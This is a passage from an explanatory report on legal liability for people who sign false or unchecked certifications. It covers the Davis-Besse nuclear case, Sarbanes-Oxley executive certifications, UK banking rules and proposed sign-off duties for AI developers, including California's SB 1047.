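| David Geisen | Managed design engineering, signed green sheets and wrote the photograph captions | Convicted on three of five counts: three years' probation, a $7,500 fine, 200 hours of community service and a ban from the nuclear industry during probation |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Drafted the first answer, prepared the nozzle table and chose the photographs | Convicted at a separate trial and sentenced to probation |
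| Rodney Cook | Assembled the company's response | Acquitted |

Geisen and Cook stood trial together in October 2007. After three days the jury had acquitted Cook but agreed on only part of its verdict on Geisen. The judge told jurors to keep deliberating, and they convicted him of concealment and of making false statements in the two October 30 letters. They did not convict him over the October 17 letter, although it contained the same nozzle table. The trial judge called it "a close case".

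The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions of Geisen and Siemaszko on the same day in July 2010. Judge Gilbert Merritt would have given Geisen a new trial. Jurors had heard that four prosecution witnesses negotiated with the government to avoid charges, but the trial judge did not let them hear that Geisen had turned down such an offer. Merritt thought the jurors might therefore have believed Geisen was guiltier than the witnesses. He did not dispute that the evidence was sufficient to convict.

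### Knowledge or ignorance

Geisen admitted at trial that the captions contained false statements, so the main dispute was about what he had known, and much depended on whether he had watched the inspection videos. A former NRC investigator, reading from handwritten notes, testified that Geisen said in 2002 that he had watched them in August 2001. If he had watched them then, he had seen the deposits and knew that the photographs were not representative. Geisen testified that he had not reviewed the videos before writing the captions.

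His denial helped him against the charge that he knew, but if he had not watched the videos, he had vouched for inspections without looking at the best evidence of what they covered. At the prosecution's request, the judge instructed the jury on deliberate ignorance. Jurors could convict on this basis only if they were convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that Geisen "was aware of a high probability" that the submissions were false or concealed important facts. The judge warned them that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough.

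The Sixth Circuit found the instruction proper and the evidence for it sufficient. The prosecution relied on three episodes:

- **The slide.** Geisen compiled a slide for an October 11 meeting with the NRC that said videos from 1998 or 2000 had verified every nozzle to be free of popcorn deposits. He said the information came from Siemaszko's review, but Siemaszko had not yet finished the table.
- **The 1996 figure.** Geisen did not recall ever discussing face to face the claim that the 1996 inspection covered 65 of 69 nozzles, although he knew that deposits had obstructed inspections.
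- **The captions.** He wrote them from memory of earlier conversations and did not consult Siemaszko or the other engineers who knew the head.

The court also cited evidence that he had reason to suspect a problem and a motive to leave it alone. He had represented the plant in an industry group on reactors of this design and had given presentations on nozzle cracks. His colleagues told him things that were plainly inconsistent with the condition of the reactor head. His superiors badly wanted to avoid an early shutdown. The court concluded that jurors could infer from this evidence that he "deliberately chose not to inform himself".

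Geisen objected that the instruction invited jurors to convict him for being a bad manager. This was a real danger, since the prosecution had presented a lot of evidence that he was careless, and the Sixth Circuit had advised judges to use such instructions sparingly. In a later Supreme Court brief, available from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, his lawyers also argued that the supposed motive, wanting to help an employer's finances, is present in "virtually every case". The Sixth Circuit trusted the judge's warning about carelessness to prevent a mistaken verdict. It also held that any error in giving the instruction was harmless because the evidence could support a finding of actual knowledge.

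The judge's warning could help only if jurors could distinguish a manager who chose not to check from one who never got around to it. Most of the evidence the court listed concerned checks Geisen failed to make, and none of it showed him telling people to keep information from him. He resembles the head of safety who thinks the test results are very likely incomplete, does nothing about it and signs.

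The Supreme Court declined to hear Geisen's case in 2011, shortly before it decided *Global-Tech*, so no court decided whether his failures to ask would count as the deliberate steps that *Global-Tech* requires. His case remains a precedent in the Sixth Circuit, which cited it when rejecting another defendant's challenge to a deliberate-ignorance instruction (quoted on the blog Federal Tax Crimes, 2017).

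### Three NRC rules, three standards

The NRC can impose penalties for false or missing safety information without a criminal trial. Its rules set different standards for companies, their employees and their senior officers.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Knowledge standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.9 | Applicants and license holders, usually companies | Information given to the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects | None |
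| 10 CFR 50.5 | License holders, their employees and contractors | They must not deliberately submit information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate, or deliberately cause a violation | Actual knowledge |
| 10 CFR part 21 | Directors and responsible officers of companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities | They must notify the NRC of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | Information "reasonably indicating" a defect triggers the duty, but a personal fine requires a knowing and conscious failure to report |

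A company therefore breaks section 50.9 if an honest mistake makes a letter materially wrong, but the employee who made the mistake does not break section 50.5. The NRC had proposed that section 50.5 cover careless disregard, which is close to recklessness, but it dropped that proposal after public objections when it adopted the rule in 1991.

Part 21 requires officers to speak up even if nobody asks them to sign anything. The duty begins once an officer has information that would alert a reasonable person, so the officer cannot wait for certainty. To get that information to officers, Part 21 requires companies to have procedures for evaluating possible defects and passing the results to a director or responsible officer within five working days. If those procedures fail, the company may have broken the rule while the officer faces no personal fine.

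### The ban and the jury's verdict

On January 4, 2006, the NRC's staff banned Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years under section 50.5, with immediate effect. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006), the staff accused him of deliberately providing information he knew was incomplete or inaccurate. He contested the ban before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges. The staff had to meet only the civil burden of proof.

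After the conviction, the staff tried to avoid proving the accusation again by invoking collateral estoppel, a doctrine that bars a convicted defendant from disputing in a later civil case any fact that was necessary to the conviction. If the jury had found that Geisen actually knew the letters were false, the board would have had to accept that finding.

But the jury had returned a general verdict, which did not specify whether it found actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) reports that the staff conceded that deliberate ignorance fell outside section 50.5. The board therefore could not treat the conviction as proof of actual knowledge and had to decide for itself what Geisen had known. In August 2009 a majority set aside the ban because the staff had not proved actual knowledge. The Commission, the five-member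 body that heads the agency, upheld the decision a year later and called the difference between the two standards "highly significant, indeed, decisive".

Geisen had by then spent more than three and a half years under the ban. He asked the agency to pay over $250,000 of his legal costs. The board refused, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), partly because it considered the staff's case "substantially justified" even though the staff had lost. His employer had told him, in a letter offering to pay for his lawyers, that his performance had fallen below expectations but that he had not engaged in deliberate misconduct.

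The difference in standards may not be the only reason Geisen lost before the jury and won before the board. The jury may have found that he actually knew, and the board may have weighed the same facts differently. In 2015 the NRC stated that if section 50.5 had covered deliberate ignorance, the staff could have relied on the conviction. A short addition to the rule would therefore probably have kept the ban in place.

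In 2014 the NRC proposed to extend section 50.5 to deliberate ignorance, using the definition from *Global-Tech*. Five of the six commenters opposed the change. They argued that investigators would struggle to tell deliberate ignorance from recklessness or negligence, and that the NRC should not rewrite a rule because of one case in nearly 25 years. The agency maintained that the concept was well established in the courts, but dropped the proposal in October 2015. It agreed that the standard would be difficult to apply, and expected that evidence of deliberate ignorance would usually also be evidence of actual knowledge.

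Geisen's case only partly supports that last argument. The Sixth Circuit found the same evidence sufficient to show either knowledge or deliberate ignorance. The board, however, was not persuaded that he knew, even under the lower burden of proof. The difference between the two may rarely matter, but it did in the case that led the NRC to examine it.

The NRC's tribunals have continued to require actual knowledge. *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's newsletter, describes a later case in which NRC staff accused a manager named Shea of dismissing an employee partly for legally protected activity. The staff argued that they needed to show only what "a person of reasonable caution would believe". The board disagreed, with one judge dissenting, and held that the issue was what Shea himself knew.

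### A signer with nothing to suspect

The deliberate-ignorance theory worked against Geisen because he had received warnings. Suppose a new manager had joined Davis-Besse in October 2001, received the finished nozzle table and signed the green sheet without watching any videos, seeing any of Goyal's emails or knowing about the hold or the June memorandum. The signature would have supported the same false letter, but the manager would not have been aware of a high probability that it was false. Neither section 1001 nor section 50.5 would apply, however careless the manager had been.

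Even people who had received the warnings may not have suspected the worst danger. The ten acts of concealment listed in the indictment concerned deposits and inspections, not the cavity, which the plant found by chance. If Geisen had certified that the head was structurally sound, prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew or strongly suspected otherwise. He knew about the deposits, which would have been some evidence, but colleagues had blamed them on leaking joints for years, and he could have believed that explanation.

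A duty to inquire would have made it harder to stay ignorant. If the NRC had required each signer to watch the inspection videos and confirm that they had, the new manager would have had to watch the 2000 recording or knowingly make a false statement. The videos would have shown the deposits and which nozzles they hid, though not the cavity underneath.

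## Certified accounts and what two decades of executive signatures show

Since 2002, US securities law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify both their accounts and the reporting channels they rely on to know what the accounts contain. Congress imposed this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Thousands of executives have signed every quarter since, so there is more evidence about this certification than about sign-offs in aviation, engineering or nuclear power.

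### Two certifications in one Act

Section 302 of the Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires both officers to certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information "is made known" to them by others in the company, and have recently evaluated whether the controls work. Finally, they certify that they have told the auditors and the directors who oversee the audit about significant weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

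The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) implemented section 302 through Rule 13a-14. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) prohibits officers from changing the prescribed wording, even if the change seems trivial, so an executive cannot soften it with "we believe", as Omnicare did. The SEC also extended the controls beyond accounting to everything a company must disclose.

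Section 906, a criminal provision, requires a separate certificate in which the officers state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. According to the text published by GovInfo, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

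The statute doesn't define how "willfully" differs from "knowing". If courts read the word as the Justice Department reads it in section 1001, the higher maximum applies to officers who also knew that signing was unlawful. Few executives who knew their accounts were false could have thought it lawful to certify them, so the two levels may overlap almost entirely.

Neither level covers recklessness that falls short of willful blindness. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment, argued soon after the Act passed that Congress should make reckless certification a crime, but Congress has not done so.

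Section 302 does not specify a state of mind, and courts have not settled which one it requires. The leading case concerns Basin Water, a maker of water treatment units that restated its accounts for 2006 and 2007. A trial judge held that Rule 13a-14 required the company's chief executive and finance chief to sign but did not make them liable for signing something false. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading, which would have made the signature a formality, in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016). According to a summary on JD Supra, the majority did not decide what the officers must have known, but indicated that they need a sufficient basis for what they sign. In a separate opinion, Judge Carlos Bea argued that an inaccurate certification is "false" only if the officer acted knowingly or at least recklessly. Some scholars think negligence is enough.

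### When ignorance is the breach

Officers certify the accounts only as far as they know, but that qualification does not apply when they certify that they have reviewed the report and set up controls. A chief executive who sincerely believes the accounts but has no system for hearing about problems therefore signs a true statement about the accounts and a false one about the controls. The executive can hardly claim not to have known the second was false, because it describes the executive's own conduct.

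The SEC used this feature in 2004 against the chief executive of Cedric Kushner Promotions, a boxing promoter. In its complaint, quoted in *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), the SEC alleged that he had signed the annual report and the certification "without having read either document" and without taking any steps to check them. The case also involved wildly inaccurate accounts and forged auditors' reports, so the SEC would probably have sued even without section 302. But Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, pointed out that the SEC could make the same charge in much less extreme cases.

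In a later case, brought in 2014, the SEC accused two officers of QSGI, a computer equipment company in Florida, of certifying that they had evaluated its controls, although the chief executive, Marc Sherman, had taken no part in the evaluation. According to the SEC (2014), staff at a Minnesota warehouse often removed stock without recording it, and the two men hid this from the auditors. The former finance chief, Edward Cummings, settled without admitting the findings. He paid $23,000 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC could prove the statement about the evaluation false by showing that Sherman had not participated, without proving how much stock was missing.

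It is harder to punish an officer for a weak control system than for having none. The SEC declined to prescribe particular procedures and left each company to develop its own, so an officer with a weak but genuine system can argue that it was adequate. Good controls can also fail when several senior people conspire to defeat them.

In the release example, a certificate modeled on section 302 would have the head of safety state that she had designed procedures to ensure that she learned of failed or incomplete evaluations. If the only procedure was to email her, and she received hundreds of messages a day, her failure to open the memo would be evidence that the procedures did not do what she had certified. But if the company had a separate alert for broken tests and the engineer did not use it, the head of safety's statement could be true even though she missed the problem.

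### Certificates from junior staff

A chief executive cannot check the accounts of every subsidiary, so many companies ask lower-level managers to sign their own certificates, called sub-certifications or back-up certifications. A division's controller, for example, might certify to the finance chief that the division's figures are complete, listing any exceptions. Section 302 does not require these certificates, and Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's guide, notes that the section does not apply to the employees who sign them.

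Sub-certification can reveal problems because someone has to ask a specific person a specific question before each filing. An employee who would not write an unsolicited memo to the chief executive may be willing to fill in a box marked "exceptions". In the release example, a form with the question "Did every task run to completion?" would have given the engineer an obvious place to report the 90 interrupted tasks, while one with only the question of whether the evaluation was "satisfactory" might not have.

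The same forms also move blame downward. An executive accused of negligence can present the signed assurances as evidence of reasonable care, and can dismiss the manager whose assurance was wrong. That is fair if the manager lied or was careless, but less fair if the executive set the deadline, wrote vague questions and made it clear that exceptions were unwelcome. Sub-certificates can hide doubts, as the green sheets did at Davis-Besse, unless they record reservations and someone reads them. They also offer little protection if the people who sign them are running the fraud, as HealthSouth's finance chiefs were.

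### Richard Scrushy and HealthSouth

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama. The company overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. At least 15 former executives pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, including all five of its former finance chiefs. In November 2003 Scrushy became the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

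The five finance chiefs testified that Scrushy was involved, and prosecutors played secret recordings of his conversations. According to American Medical News (2005), the defense argued that he did not know his subordinates had inflated the share price to enrich themselves, and that they then blamed him to save themselves. Scrushy did not testify. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

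The Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) reported that only one of those counts concerned certification. Jurors who doubted that Scrushy knew of the fraud could not logically convict him of knowingly certifying its results. Section 906 therefore gave prosecutors another charge but did not make their case easier to prove. Some lawyers the newspaper interviewed attributed the acquittal mainly to his popularity in Birmingham. The same year, a New York jury convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, who also said he had not known of his company's fraud. The judge in that trial had instructed jurors that deliberate avoidance could count as knowledge.

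HealthSouth's shareholders also sued Scrushy on the company's behalf, and Judge Allwin Horn heard the case without a jury. This time Scrushy testified and denied wrongdoing. Horn ruled in 2009 that he "knew of and participated in" the false reports, according to Insurance Journal's *HealthSouth CEO Scrushy Ordered to Pay Shareholders $2.9 Billion* (2009).

Horn had to weigh Scrushy's word against that of six witnesses who had all committed felonies. He relied partly on Scrushy's testimony, in an earlier lawsuit, about the financial information a chief executive must receive. The D&O Diary's *The 3 Billion Man and Other Web Notes* (2009) reports that Horn called this testimony an "unwitting confession". He reasoned that a fraud of even a billion dollars could not have continued for years without the chief executive's knowledge. The inference is plausible, but it works best for a fraud this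 large and long, and would be weak evidence against an executive who missed one bad quarter or a head of safety who missed one failed test.

| Proceeding | What the other side had to prove about Scrushy's knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial, 2005 | That he knew, beyond a reasonable doubt | Acquitted on 36 counts |
| Claim for repayment of bonuses, 2006 | Nothing | Ordered to repay them |
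| Shareholders' claims over the fraud, 2009 | That he knew, on the civil burden of proof | Ordered to pay $2.876 billion |

The damages included $1.147 billion in extra borrowing and related costs, $457.6 million for repairing the company's financial records, and almost $1 billion in interest. The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld the judgment in *Scrushy v. Tucker* (2011), though Scrushy could have paid at most a fraction of it.

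Horn decided the claim over the bonuses first, without a trial. Scrushy had received them for profit targets that HealthSouth had not met, so he had to return them even if he was innocent. "Knowledge is immaterial under the law of unjust enrichment," Horn wrote, as CFO's *Scrushy Ordered to Repay Bonuses* (2006) reported.

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies a similar idea to all public companies. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must return the bonuses they received and the profits they made on company shares in the 12 months after the false accounts appeared. The Ninth Circuit held in *Jensen* that the officers must repay this money even if the misconduct was someone else's. The rule resembles strict liability, but it is easier to defend than John Park's conviction because it takes back money without making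 the officer a criminal.

One of the guilty pleas is some evidence that the new certificates changed behavior. Weston Smith, HealthSouth's finance chief when the Act passed, reported the full extent of the fraud to the authorities. According to an account from the University of Wollongong, he did so partly because of the penalties in the new law, but he also realized that investigators were about to detect the fraud. He might therefore have come forward without the Act.

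### How the SEC has used the certification

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, reviewed more than two decades of SEC enforcement of Rule 13a-14. They argue that the rule covers negligent as well as intentional false certification, which would be easier for the SEC to prove than fraud. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC has never brought a case based only on an officer's negligent certification, and has apparently brought just one based only on a knowingly false certification. It usually adds the certification charge to a fraud case.

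From 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under the rule, compared with 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone. Most of the officers accused under the rule worked at very small public companies. Steinberg and Steinberg describe action against officers of the large US companies in the S&P 500 as "nearly nonexistent".

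They attribute this to a deliberate policy of sparing senior executives from liability for neglect. It could also be that large companies, which have more lawyers and auditors, make fewer false certifications, or that the SEC sees little point in a negligence case when it can prove fraud. But HealthSouth, Enron and WorldCom were all large, and it seems unlikely that no S&P 500 officer has signed carelessly since 2002. The SEC has settled many certification claims on the basis of negligence, but officers who refuse to settle face a fraud claim as well, so courts have had little opportunity to decide whether negligence is enough for liability.

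Lawrence Cunningham (2025) told a House committee that officer certifications and board oversight should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate". That would make companies cheaper to regulate, but regulation would rely more on officer certifications, and the SEC seldom enforces the rules on those.

### Did the certificates change accounts or share prices?

Before the Act took effect, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by August 14, 2002. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) compared companies whose heads certified by that date with the few whose heads did not. Neither share prices nor trading diverged between the two groups, which suggests that investors learned nothing from the signatures. Beverly Hirtle (2006), who studied only bank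 holding companies, found that their shares rose when their heads certified, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge.

Both findings may be right. Investors probably already knew which large industrial companies were in trouble. A bank's loans are harder to value from outside, so investors might learn more from a sworn statement by its executives. But studies of share prices measure what investors learned on a particular day. An executive who spent weeks checking the accounts before signing could have improved them greatly without moving the price.

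Managers can inflate reported profits through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or through business decisions, for example by cutting research spending just before the end of a quarter. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined company accounts and found that manipulation of estimates increased until 2002 and fell after the Act, while manipulation through business decisions became more common. If the certificates contributed to this shift, they may have pushed some executives toward a method that leaves the accounts accurate.

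The study cannot separate the effect of the certificates from the effects of other changes at the time. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required tests of internal controls, and prosecutors were putting well-known executives on trial. Nearly every public company came under section 302 within weeks, so there were no similar companies without signatures to compare them with. Romano (2004), a Yale law professor, concluded from the research available when Congress acted that the Act's corporate governance requirements were poorly supported and should be optional. Optional requirements would have let researchers compare companies that signed with those that did not, although the companies with the most to hide would presumably have declined to sign.

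### Naming the auditor, and a retracted experiment

Rules on auditors give somewhat better comparisons. British audit reports used to carry only the audit firm's name. For financial years that began on or after April 6, 2008, the partner in charge had to sign in their own name. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, 2013) compared audits before and after the change. After it, companies relied less on unusual accounting estimates and were less likely to narrowly meet a profit target. Auditors charged higher fees and more often issued qualified opinions, which record reservations about the accounts.

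The new rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons for caution. Carcello and Li tried to allow for this by comparing British companies with companies abroad. It is harder to separate the rule's effect from that of a new crime that came into force at the same time. Under section 507 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor who knowingly or recklessly causes an audit report to contain something materially misleading can be fined. The improvement may have come from the signature, the threat of prosecution or both.

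The United States introduced a milder rule in 2017. Audit firms must name the partner who led each audit in a form filed with the auditors' regulator, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report personally. *What's in a Name?* (Lauren Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in audits under the rule with the change over the same period in several comparison groups, to remove the effect of shared trends such as a recession. The study found little evidence that naming partners improved audits. Audit firms already knew who led each audit and could discipline them, so publication may have added little. The study covered only the first years of the rule, before investors had much time to build a record of each partner's mistakes.

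Moving the signature to the top of a form has not proved a reliable way to make people more honest. Lisa Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed before filling in a form than if they signed at the bottom afterward. In one of their studies, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10 percent more miles, which would raise their premiums. Ariella Kristal and colleagues (2020), a group that included all five original authors, did not find the effect in five related experiments with 4,559 participants or in a direct repetition with 1,235. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

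The failed replication is good evidence that moving the signature line does not make people more honest. But everyone in the main comparison signed, so it isn't evidence that signatures are useless. Participants also didn't risk prison, their careers or a colleague producing a memo that contradicted them. No experiment has randomly assigned executives to sign or not to sign under real penalties, and it is hard to imagine a regulator permitting one.

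### Reasonable steps in British banks

After the 2008 banking crisis, Britain made senior bankers responsible for specific areas of the business instead of asking them to certify that their banks were sound. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent it.

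This is a negligence standard, and the regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but reversed this in May 2016, about two months after the regime began. The standard includes a duty to inquire, since asking questions is often the most obvious reasonable step.

A separate crime applies when a bank fails. Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, prosecutors must prove that:

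- the senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank did business, or failed to take steps that could have prevented it;
- the manager was aware at the time that the decision might cause the bank to fail;
- the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected; and
- the decision did cause the failure.

The crime carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, and its standard of fault is close to recklessness under the Model Penal Code. No senior manager has been convicted of it. Prosecutors can bring a charge only after a bank collapses, and they must then trace the collapse to a particular decision.

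Regulators have punished few people under the civil rules either. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He was chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when the bank's move to a new computer system left many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB's supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but the regulator found that Abarca had not ensured that the bank obtained enough assurance of this. The regulator could fine him even if he did not know the system would fail. Executives who rely on sub-certificates could be liable in the same way if they never ask what those certificates are based on.

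In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks behave, banned former Barclays chief executive Jes Staley from senior roles. It found that he had recklessly approved a letter from the bank that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 and set his fine at about £1.1 million. Section 906 would not punish this kind of recklessness.

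In July 2025 the British Treasury and the two regulators proposed to simplify the regime, aiming eventually to halve its administrative burden, and scheduled the first rule changes for 2026. The proposals would reduce the number of appointments that need a regulator's advance approval and remove from statute the requirement that banks certify each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs. They would keep the duty to take reasonable steps.

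### A Sarbanes-Oxley Act for AI

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a paper published in February 2026, proposes applying the American model to AI developers. It argues that developers resemble public companies before 2002, because they report on their own products, know far more than their customers or regulators, and profit from favorable reports. It would copy the Act's requirements for personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It also adds two rules with no financial counterpart. Developers would have to disclose features that make a system seem human, and they could not avoid responsibility by treating the AI as a legal person.

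The comparison is sound as far as incentives go. The paper's claim that AI companies face no personal liability for misrepresentation is too strong, since section 1001 already covers a developer's employee who knowingly lies to a federal agency. A bigger difficulty is that there are no rules for assessing how dangerous an AI model is comparable to those in accounting. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, and investigators can use them to show that a set of accounts is wrong. False profits also tend to be exposed eventually because the company runs out of cash, but an underestimate of a model's danger might not be discovered until someone misused the model.

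Audits could help check the factual claims in a certificate. *Financial Assurance*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has certified. A certificate therefore gives an auditor a specific claim to test, such as whether the model attempted all 200 tasks. But auditors need their own liability rules, and *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) argues that legislators should not simply apply strict liability proposals from financial markets to those who check AI systems. It favors publishing testing methods and standards along with short certificates or scores for individual systems.

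The record of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that a statement about controls, like the one in section 302, is more worth copying than section 906. A copy of section 906 would barely change what prosecutors must prove, because they would still need to show that the signer knew the truth. A statement about controls would be more useful because it obliges the signer to build a way of finding out. Its wording should be specific, because "I have procedures to ensure that incomplete evaluations are reported to me before release, and I tested them this month" is easier to disprove than "our internal controls are effective".

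A rule requiring executives to repay bonuses could also work without proof of what anyone knew, but it needs a trigger, which in finance is a restatement of the accounts. For AI, the trigger could be a correction to a published evaluation, such as the change from 9 solved tasks to 70, if misconduct had caused the error. The rule would have to cover corrections that outsiders force on a company as well as those it volunteers, because otherwise executives would have a reason not to repeat tests.

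An agency enforcing a sign-off law would mostly deal with large, well-funded developers, and the SEC has almost never pursued officers of such companies under Rule 13a-14. A legislature could make similar inaction less likely by requiring the agency to investigate every corrected safety evaluation and publish its reasons if it took no action against the signer.

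## California's perjury clause for AI developers and what replaced it

In 2024 California came close to requiring a senior executive at each frontier developer to certify the company's safety compliance under penalty of perjury, which would have made a knowingly false certificate a crime. The requirement was part of Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. The legislature removed the perjury clause before passing the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. The law California enacted in 2025 does not require any individual to sign.

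### Three certificates

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later versions added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It targeted "hazardous capabilities", such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have sent three kinds of certificate to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The table compares the April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the June 5 text, which followed several rounds of amendment.

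| Certificate | What it had to contain | Named signer | Perjury clause, April 8 | Perjury clause, June 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, to exempt a model from most duties | The basis for concluding that the model would have no hazardous capability | None | Yes | Yes |
| After training | A statement of compliance, with the methods and results of the capability tests | None | No | Yes |
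| Every year, for models without an exemption | A statement of compliance, with an assessment of the model's hazards | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | No | Yes |

In April, the perjury clause and the named officer were attached to different documents. By June, the officer who signed the annual certificate also faced the criminal penalty.

That officer certified matters of fact, such as whether the company had given the agency its safety protocol (its written rules for managing risk) and could shut the model down promptly, as well as matters of judgment. For example, the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a catastrophe, so an officer who certified compliance was also certifying that no such risk remained.

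The bill had a separate rule for honest error, but only for the exemption before training. A developer that wrongly exempted a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the safety duties. An exemption was "unreasonable" if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, for example, another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. This was close to a negligence standard, and it applied to the company. In the June version of the bill, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, and the penalty for later violations could reach 30 percent.

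### Could an executive have gone to jail for a wrong prediction?

Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, promoted the claim that AI developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury", and that good-faith mistakes and harms caused by a model aren't either. *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), from the think tank Brookings, supported Wiener, explaining that a California prosecutor has to prove that the defendant willfully stated that information was true while knowing it was false.

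The bill's text does not support Y Combinator's claim. A developer that failed to foresee misuse could have lost its exemption and faced a civil penalty, but no clause made that failure a crime. To convict an officer, a prosecutor would have had to prove that a certificate contained a false statement and show what the officer knew when signing it.

Wiener was right about honest mistakes, but swearing to a prediction was still difficult. In June the bill required a developer claiming an exemption to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The developer had to allow for changes after training, including by outsiders who might retrain the model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. At the time of signing, no one could use logs to check whether such a statement was true.

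The reasoning in *Omnicare* suggests that a court might take a sworn prediction to imply that the signer believes it and has some basis for it. On that reading, an officer who certified that the safeguards would work while privately expecting them to fail would be lying, whatever happened later, but one who believed in the safeguards and was mistaken would not.

An officer who doesn't know whether the statement is true is a harder case. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. California courts have accepted an honest belief in the statement as a defense, so the section does not make every error perjury. But it could still apply to an executive who swore that the company had complied with every duty without having formed any view on whether it had. The head of safety who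 knew that nobody had checked the new testing software, but thought the results were probably fine, would be a borderline case. "Perjury requires knowing falsehood" is therefore a fair summary of California law, but it slightly understates the risk for someone who signs without checking.

The bill gave careful signers some protection. The annual certificate had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model "may reasonably possess" and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would be insufficient. An officer with doubts could have stated them in the certificate. Omitting them would have been dangerous, because an email expressing an omitted doubt is much better evidence of a lie than a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

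Brookings also noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often, because intent is hard to prove. Some critics worried that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause anyway. That concern was more reasonable than Y Combinator's. After a disaster, investigators would have an obvious reason to search the messages of an executive who had sworn that no unreasonable risk remained, and even an innocent executive could spend years under investigation before being cleared.

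### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced the certifications with "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state attorney general, and removed the penalty of perjury. The bill no longer created any new criminal liability. A false statement would fall under existing California law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

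Brookings thought that removing the perjury clause might make little difference because convictions are so rare. That may be right about prosecutions, but nobody had the chance to find out whether the threat would have made executives check more carefully before signing.

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, which based the duty on what a developer did rather than on how confident it could be about the result. A developer that ran every test a careful company would run might still be unable to give reasonable assurance that a model was safe, because the tests were not good enough, but it could have met its duty under the new wording. Brookings expected the change to bring less rigor on safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

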